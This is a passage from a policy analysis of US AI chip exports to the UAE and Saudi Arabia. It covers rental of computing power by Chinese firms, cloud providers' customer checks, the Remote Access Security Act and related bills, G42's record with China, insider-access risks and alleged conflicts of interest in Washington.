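The shares are approximate because the chip models differ. The GB300 is newer than the B200 and faster at some kinds of work, so the shares of computing power are probably somewhat lower. The multiples rest on the assumption that INF Tech's chips perform like B200s.

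Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That seems to understate their power. If 2,300 B200s ran for three months at 40 percent of peak speed, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, close to outside estimates for the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. An operator could give a Chinese developer a useful amount of computing power by renting out a small part of a 35,000-chip site.

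Chinese companies may be renting computing power equal to a total of 670,000 H100s, according to reports cited in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on the bill of that name by the think tank IAPS. This would raise China's supply of advanced AI computing by about 60 percent. One 35,000-chip license covers the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, measured by the speed of 8-bit operations, or 12 percent of the rented total. The UAE's reported allowance of up to 500,000 chips a year would exceed that total if the chips were as powerful as those under the license. The Gulf could become a larger source of rented computing power for Chinese companies than any now known, though no one expects them to rent all of these chips.

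### What a cloud provider can see and refuse

A hyperscaler knows a good deal about a customer who wants thousands of chips. It negotiates a contract, checks the customer's credit and learns who will pay. It can ask who owns the company and refuse service if it isn't satisfied with the answers. It also sees how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Tencent's deal worked out at $80,000 a chip, and a purchase that large isn't made with a credit card under a false name.

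The provider usually knows less about the work itself. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, though Tan notes that they have the technical ability. Banks and governments would be unlikely to put their data in a cloud if its owner read it. A provider can therefore detect a large, sustained computation more easily than it can tell which model the customer is training, or for whom.

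Intermediaries are a harder problem. A Chinese developer can work through a company whose ownership is difficult to trace, or divide a project among providers that don't compare records. Each provider may then see an acceptable customer below the limit. A legitimate tenant can also resell its capacity to customers the hyperscaler hasn't checked. These methods get more expensive and more conspicuous as a project grows, because training a large model works best on many chips in one place. Customer checks should therefore be fairly good at stopping another rental as large as Tencent's, but much worse at stopping small ones.

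American providers have an advantage here over newer companies because they already run large compliance departments and sell to the US government. But they also want customers. Tan says American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and expects much of the region's computing power to serve Chinese customers on five- to seven-year contracts. Although American ownership did not produce the rule against serving such customers, it makes such a rule easier to enforce.

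### Stargate UAE and the argument from full capacity

Defenders of the Gulf deals also reply that American tenants will fill the campuses, and a chip running ChatGPT can't be rented to a Chinese company at the same time.

Stargate UAE is the main example. The partners announced it in May 2025 as a 1-gigawatt part of the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. CEPA's estimate for the whole campus implies that 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 GB300s and the full gigawatt about 500,000. Construction has continued despite the war with Iran.

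OpenAI emphasized at the announcement that it had developed the project in close coordination with the US government, but that is little evidence of who may use the chips. A better reason for confidence is that OpenAI needs enormous computing capacity for its own models and does not offer its services in China. That reason applies to the data halls for as long as OpenAI occupies them.

The argument is weaker when the tenant is itself a cloud provider. If Oracle or Microsoft leases a hall and rents out the chips, someone still has to check who its customers are. The argument also doesn't cover the capacity that G42 keeps. G42's reported fifth of the UAE's allowance would be up to 100,000 chips a year, nearly seven times as many as in Tencent's deal. A tenancy can also end. If OpenAI needed less capacity in Abu Dhabi than it had planned, G42 would have to find another tenant for very expensive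 machines.

### The bills in Congress

BIS based the November rule on its power over chips because it has not considered cloud services to be within its authority. The Remote Access Security Act would give it that authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a narrower version the month before.

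| Bill | What it would cover | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act, House text | Foreign persons' use of controlled items over a network, apparently including hosted software | Passed the House |
| Remote Access Security Act, Senate text | Use of listed items through rented infrastructure by persons from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Not passed; leaders agreed to put remote-access language in the annual defense bill |
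| Cloud Security Act (Moolenaar and Gottheimer) | Cloud providers' reports of suspected misuse, and possibly identity checks | Introduced in the House in June 2026 |

The two versions of the Remote Access Security Act differ mainly in which cloud services they cover. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, gives the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center. The Senate version would let the Commerce Department require a license for such a rental.

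But it covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer rents the machines and installs its own software. IAPS points out that the same firm could train its model on a managed platform, where the provider also supplies the software, and fall outside the definition. IAPS wants the Senate to add platforms. The House text seems to go further and include finished software, which could let BIS control foreign access to American AI models as well as chips.

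Neither version would itself ban rentals, because BIS would still have to write the rules. Freshfields notes that the bill lets BIS decide which chips, countries and customers to include. For the Gulf, a law would mainly give the November rule a firmer legal basis. It would also let BIS control rentals inside the United States. Sales of chips to American companies in the United States are not exports, so a developer that Microsoft turned away in Abu Dhabi might still be able to rent chips in Texas.

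Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed their bill in June 2026. Descriptions of it are hard to reconcile. In the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar said it would "require" cloud platforms to verify their users' identities. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), by the news agency IANS, describes a bill that would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. The committee's announcement says companies now face legal risks if they give customer records to the government. Removing those risks would help a hyperscaler that notices misuse, but a voluntary system does little about providers that choose not to look for it.

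The defense bill is the most likely route into law. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed a package of chip measures for it on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval the package needed from congressional leaders, and that the package includes remote-access language McCormick supports. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

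### The case against strict rental controls

Some objections concern the intelligence Washington would lose. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer using a Microsoft server may reveal something about its progress. Tan raises this possibility but leaves open how valuable the information is. He also suspects that Chinese companies already prefer data centers outside the United States because they know Washington can collect more inside the country. Companies with the most to hide are presumably less likely than others to choose an American provider in Abu Dhabi.

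Controls also cost money, because providers would have to investigate customers and BIS, already short of staff, would have to check the providers. But the burden depends on the threshold. If it is several hundred advanced chips, an operator can examine a small number of very large contracts and leave ordinary business customers alone. China may also retaliate. It restricted rare-earth exports after the US expanded its controls in 2025, and it denounced the measures proposed for the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

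The most common objection to strict terms in the Gulf is that they would drive its governments to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, but Huawei would need enough chips to sell them. Tan reports that Chinese providers face a severe near-term shortage of AI chips for export, while Beijing presses Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips. Tencent would also have less reason to pay $1.2 billion to rent Nvidia chips in Japan if Huawei had plenty of competitive chips to spare.

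The threat to switch to Chinese chips is also believable only if Washington's demands are burdensome enough to justify it. Under a ban on renting to Chinese companies, G42 or Humain would lose some customers but keep their access to Nvidia's chips, and they could still sell to the rest of the world. Neither seems to have much reason to give that up for Huawei's hardware, which is slower and scarce. They would have more reason to switch if the terms delayed every shipment or let Washington inspect every customer's work, and Huawei's supply will probably grow. The argument is a reason to keep the rules narrow and revisit them as China's exports increase, but in late 2026 it is a poor reason to let Chinese companies rent the chips.

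## Whether the operators, their Gulf partners and their overseers can be relied on

Rack counts and customer checks protect the chips only if the people responsible carry them out even when doing so costs money or offends a partner. Microsoft's arrangement with G42 is the most developed example of an American company in the Gulf promising to do this.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Microsoft says the agreement is binding and requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards when they secure sites and networks, export or share technology, handle data, deploy AI and check who their customers are. Microsoft also says it consulted both governments and members of Congress from both parties on the draft.

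Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between Microsoft and G42. The US government is not formally a party to it, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, so Microsoft would have to act if G42 broke a promise. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Microsoft has the right to audit how G42 uses the technology. Unlike a license condition, that right did not depend on BIS continuing to require licenses.

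But Microsoft has reasons not to press G42 too hard. It owns part of the company, serves Emirati customers with it and plans to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. Smith, who sits on G42's board, told Semafor that G42 should eventually get its own licenses (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, 2025). He may well be right, but his board seat means he isn't an independent judge of the company.

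Microsoft's licenses covered fewer chips than its prominence in the debate suggests. Under the Biden administration it built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a model from 2020. In September 2025 the Trump administration let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more, as GB300s. Microsoft does not explain how it converts GB300s to A100s, but on BIS's measure of processing performance an A100 scores about 5,000 and a GB300 about 60,000, so the 2025 licenses would cover roughly 5,000 GB300s. Two months later the Commerce Department allowed G42 up to 35,000.

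Outsiders can confirm the investment and the board seat. Two administrations with different views on chip exports gave Microsoft licenses, which is some evidence that its safeguards satisfied officials. Outsiders can't read the assurance agreement or the audits, or learn how many customers Microsoft has turned away. There is no public evidence that Microsoft has let a barred user reach its UAE chips, but Microsoft is the main source on its own compliance.

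### G42's record with China

G42 had extensive Chinese ties before the Microsoft deal. Huawei supplied servers and other equipment for its data centers, and Fortune (2023) reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had promised to phase out Huawei hardware. G42 also owned shares in ByteDance and worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI.

In a January letter (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024), Mike Gallagher, the committee's Republican chairman at the time, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, BIS's main trade blacklist. He alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. Much of his evidence concerned G42's research partners and Xiao's positions at other companies. Gallagher warned of a "significant risk" that American hardware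 would be diverted, but he did not identify a case where this had happened.

G42 "categorically" denied the allegations, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). The company called its Chinese partnerships standard practice for a global technology company and said its strategy since 2022 had been not to engage with Chinese companies in advanced technology. That date is hard to reconcile with G42's further partnership with BGI on the Emirati genome program in March 2023, which the Washington Institute describes. Xiao was also still promising to phase out Huawei at the end of that year.

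In a July letter, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher, asked for a formal intelligence assessment of G42 before Microsoft transferred more sensitive technology (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to China-linked entities, including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls. The government has not published any such assessment. When the Gulf deals emerged in May 2025, Moolenaar cited these concerns and called for verifiable guardrails.

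The most serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology that the Chinese military then used to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. It was unclear whether G42 knew about the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, calls G42's involvement unconfirmed. The allegation does not concern AI chips, and the alleged transfer came before G42 promised to give up Huawei. If the intelligence is right, though, useful technology has already reached the Chinese military through G42.

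Other evidence suggests that G42 has changed. It removed Huawei equipment to secure Microsoft's investment, and a Biden White House adviser, Tarun Chhabra, called the deal a "positive development" for that reason, according to Fortune (2024). A CIA officer, Jonny Gannon, went to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to investigate G42's leadership, suppliers and security. His work helped ease American suspicions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Gannon presumably saw far more than any outside critic, but Emirati officials also learned through him what Washington wanted, so he ended up helping the company he was assessing.

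G42's sale of its Chinese investments is less reassuring than it sounds, because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, still controls them. He is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that he controls both G42 and the investment vehicle that bought the holdings.

G42 itself runs the Regulated Technology Environment, its set of controls on the American chips. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture", which would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. This could give Washington an independent check, depending largely on whether the data comes directly from the machines or through G42's staff. Neither side has published that detail.

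### What "become U.S. companies" would change

G42 and Core42 can buy chips without a license until April 6, 2027, and BIS wants them to become American companies by then. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42, according to Just Security. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, with a new corporate entity in the United States as another option. G42 declined to comment, according to TNW, and no sale is publicly known.

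If G42 only moved its legal home to Delaware, US courts and regulators could reach its records and executives more easily, but Sheikh Tahnoon could still control it. American majority ownership would change more if the new owners chose the board and managers. G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, and BIS evidently does not consider that enough. Export law already forbids G42 to send the chips to China, whoever owns the company, so American ownership would mainly make that law easier to enforce.

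It could also widen G42's access. Under the Federal Register text, a listed American company's approval also covers its subsidiaries. If BIS gave G42 the same terms, the approval could cover Presight AI, a subsidiary that Gallagher wanted the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting. BIS has not announced a plan to do this.

### Humain and Saudi Arabia

Humain has a much shorter record because Saudi Arabia launched it only in May 2025. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has promised not to buy Huawei equipment. The known ties to China are in other parts of the Saudi state. Lawfare reported that the venture capital arm of Aramco, the state oil company, joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024, and that Huawei's cloud business is helping the government build a data platform in Riyadh. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025.

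Saudi Arabia has kept warmer ties with Chinese companies than the UAE has, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*, though the UAE's TAMM government platform still relies on Tencent's cloud. But a former senior US official told Middle East Eye that the Saudis "might be a little better" and doubted that the UAE would be loyal to the United States.

Critics accuse G42 itself of dealings with the Chinese military, whereas the case against Humain rests on what its owner, the Saudi state, does elsewhere. Humain has no bad record, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the company is less than two years old. Washington has more leverage over Humain than over G42, because Humain still needs a license for its chips and BIS can refuse the next one.

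### Who can log in

A dishonest administrator with enough privileges could create an account for a Chinese user, assign chips to it and perhaps delete the record, all without moving hardware or signing a contract. Operators can reduce this risk by screening staff, requiring two people to approve sensitive commands and storing logs where local administrators can't edit them, but the July 2026 rule requires none of these measures.

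Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff from 40 countries in the UAE, including nearly 100 employees who are engineers. It does not disclose how many can administer the AI servers or whether it limits that work by nationality. Any operator in the UAE has to recruit widely, because only about 15 percent of the country's AI talent was educated there, according to an estimate cited by Just Security. Screening therefore means checking people's histories in dozens of countries, some of which won't cooperate.

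American companies have made serious mistakes with staff access at home. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but often lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft had followed a rule about who could access the systems while defeating much of its purpose, even for a customer with strong reasons to insist on security. It stopped using China-based engineers for this work after the report.

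Linwei Ding, a Google engineer in California, copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers over about a year while secretly working with Chinese companies. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be there while he was in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

Ding stole information, which is easier to hide than a large training run. One corrupt administrator might hide the misuse of a few dozen chips for a while, but hiding the misuse of thousands would probably require managers' help. Large-scale misuse therefore depends more on the company's intentions than on its screening of individual engineers.

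### What a host government could demand

Just Security warned in 2025 that the Gulf states could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips if they decided the deals no longer suited them. An open seizure would be self-defeating in most circumstances, because Washington would know at once and could cut off new chips, spare parts and software support. The UAE government also has little need to take Microsoft's chips for its own use, because its agencies can now buy such chips without a license.

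A secret order would be harder to detect. The government could tell local staff to accept a particular customer, or to keep an incident from the Americans, and employees who live in Abu Dhabi would find it hard to refuse. The UAE's national security adviser already chairs G42. Some commentators have proposed "data embassies", in which US law would govern data stored in a Gulf data center. That might give an American company legal grounds to refuse an order, but it would not protect the company's staff.

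How likely the UAE is to help Chinese companies get around the controls is a matter of judgment. Middle East Eye reported that the Biden administration pressed the UAE in 2021 to stop a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that US officials suspected had a military purpose, and that leaked intelligence later suggested work had continued. But the UAE has since supported the United States in the war with Iran, and it would risk its whole AI industry by helping Chinese companies in this way.

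Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has publicly opposed putting too much of this hardware under such governments. It supported the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and called for keeping chips in democratic countries. In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He argued that it would be much harder to stay at the forefront of AI without Gulf money.

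Amodei distinguished accepting Gulf money from building data centers in the Gulf. He reasoned that a government could use a large AI cluster on its territory for military power or as leverage over democracies, but that a purely financial stake would not give an investor that ability. He admitted that the investments would probably enrich dictators and that the hope of more money could give Gulf governments some "soft power" over Anthropic. Critics accused the company of hypocrisy, as Amodei had predicted.

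Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic funding round in September 2025. MGX, the Abu Dhabi technology investor, now backs both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Microsoft offers Anthropic's models on its chips in the UAE. Amodei's worry about soft power applies at least as much to OpenAI. Sheikh Tahnoon controls MGX and chairs G42, OpenAI's landlord at Stargate UAE. OpenAI may still report a breach by G42, but that would mean accusing a company run by one of OpenAI's backers.

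### Conflicts of interest in Washington

Sheikh Tahnoon also has financial ties to the family of President Trump, whose officials approve the chip exports. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* describes these ties, relying largely on press reports. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to the sheikh agreed to pay about $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial. Trump and his sons had founded this cryptocurrency company with Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoffs at least $31 million. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

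In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use its digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The administration agreed the UAE chip framework that month and approved G42's chips in November. The Democrats list ten policy decisions that favored the UAE and say these raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. After BIS eased the rules again in July 2026 and promised to review MGX's applications favorably, Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision "corrupt".

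The White House has denied any conflict of interest and said Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children. World Liberty has said that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the sale and that the sale had nothing to do with chips. Helberg told Congress that the United States wants to export AI chips, so critics were wrong to assume the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties to China.

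The payments and the approvals are well documented, but the claim that the payments led to the approvals is inferred from their timing. ChinaTechNews found no evidence in the July rule that the World Liberty dealings had influenced it. The administration had other reasons to approve the sales, including the UAE's support against Iran and American companies' wish to sell there. Humain received the same 35,000-chip allowance as G42 on the same day, but this is only weak evidence that World Liberty made no difference, because Saudi Arabia has courted Trump's family too.

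None of this is evidence that a chip or an hour of computing power has reached China. An official's motives don't determine whether the security conditions are good or whether chips leak. But motives matter here because the conditions are secret, so the public has to take the Commerce Department's word that G42's and Humain's security requirements are "rigorous". That assurance is less credible because the president's family has received money from a company linked to G42's chairman. The conflict also makes it harder to trust that Washington would punish G42 for a violation, since that would mean punishing a business partner of the president's family.

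Publishing the conditions would remove part of this problem. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, urged the Commerce Department to do so, mainly to give companies enough certainty to invest. Publication would also let critics judge the safeguards without first settling why officials approved the sales.
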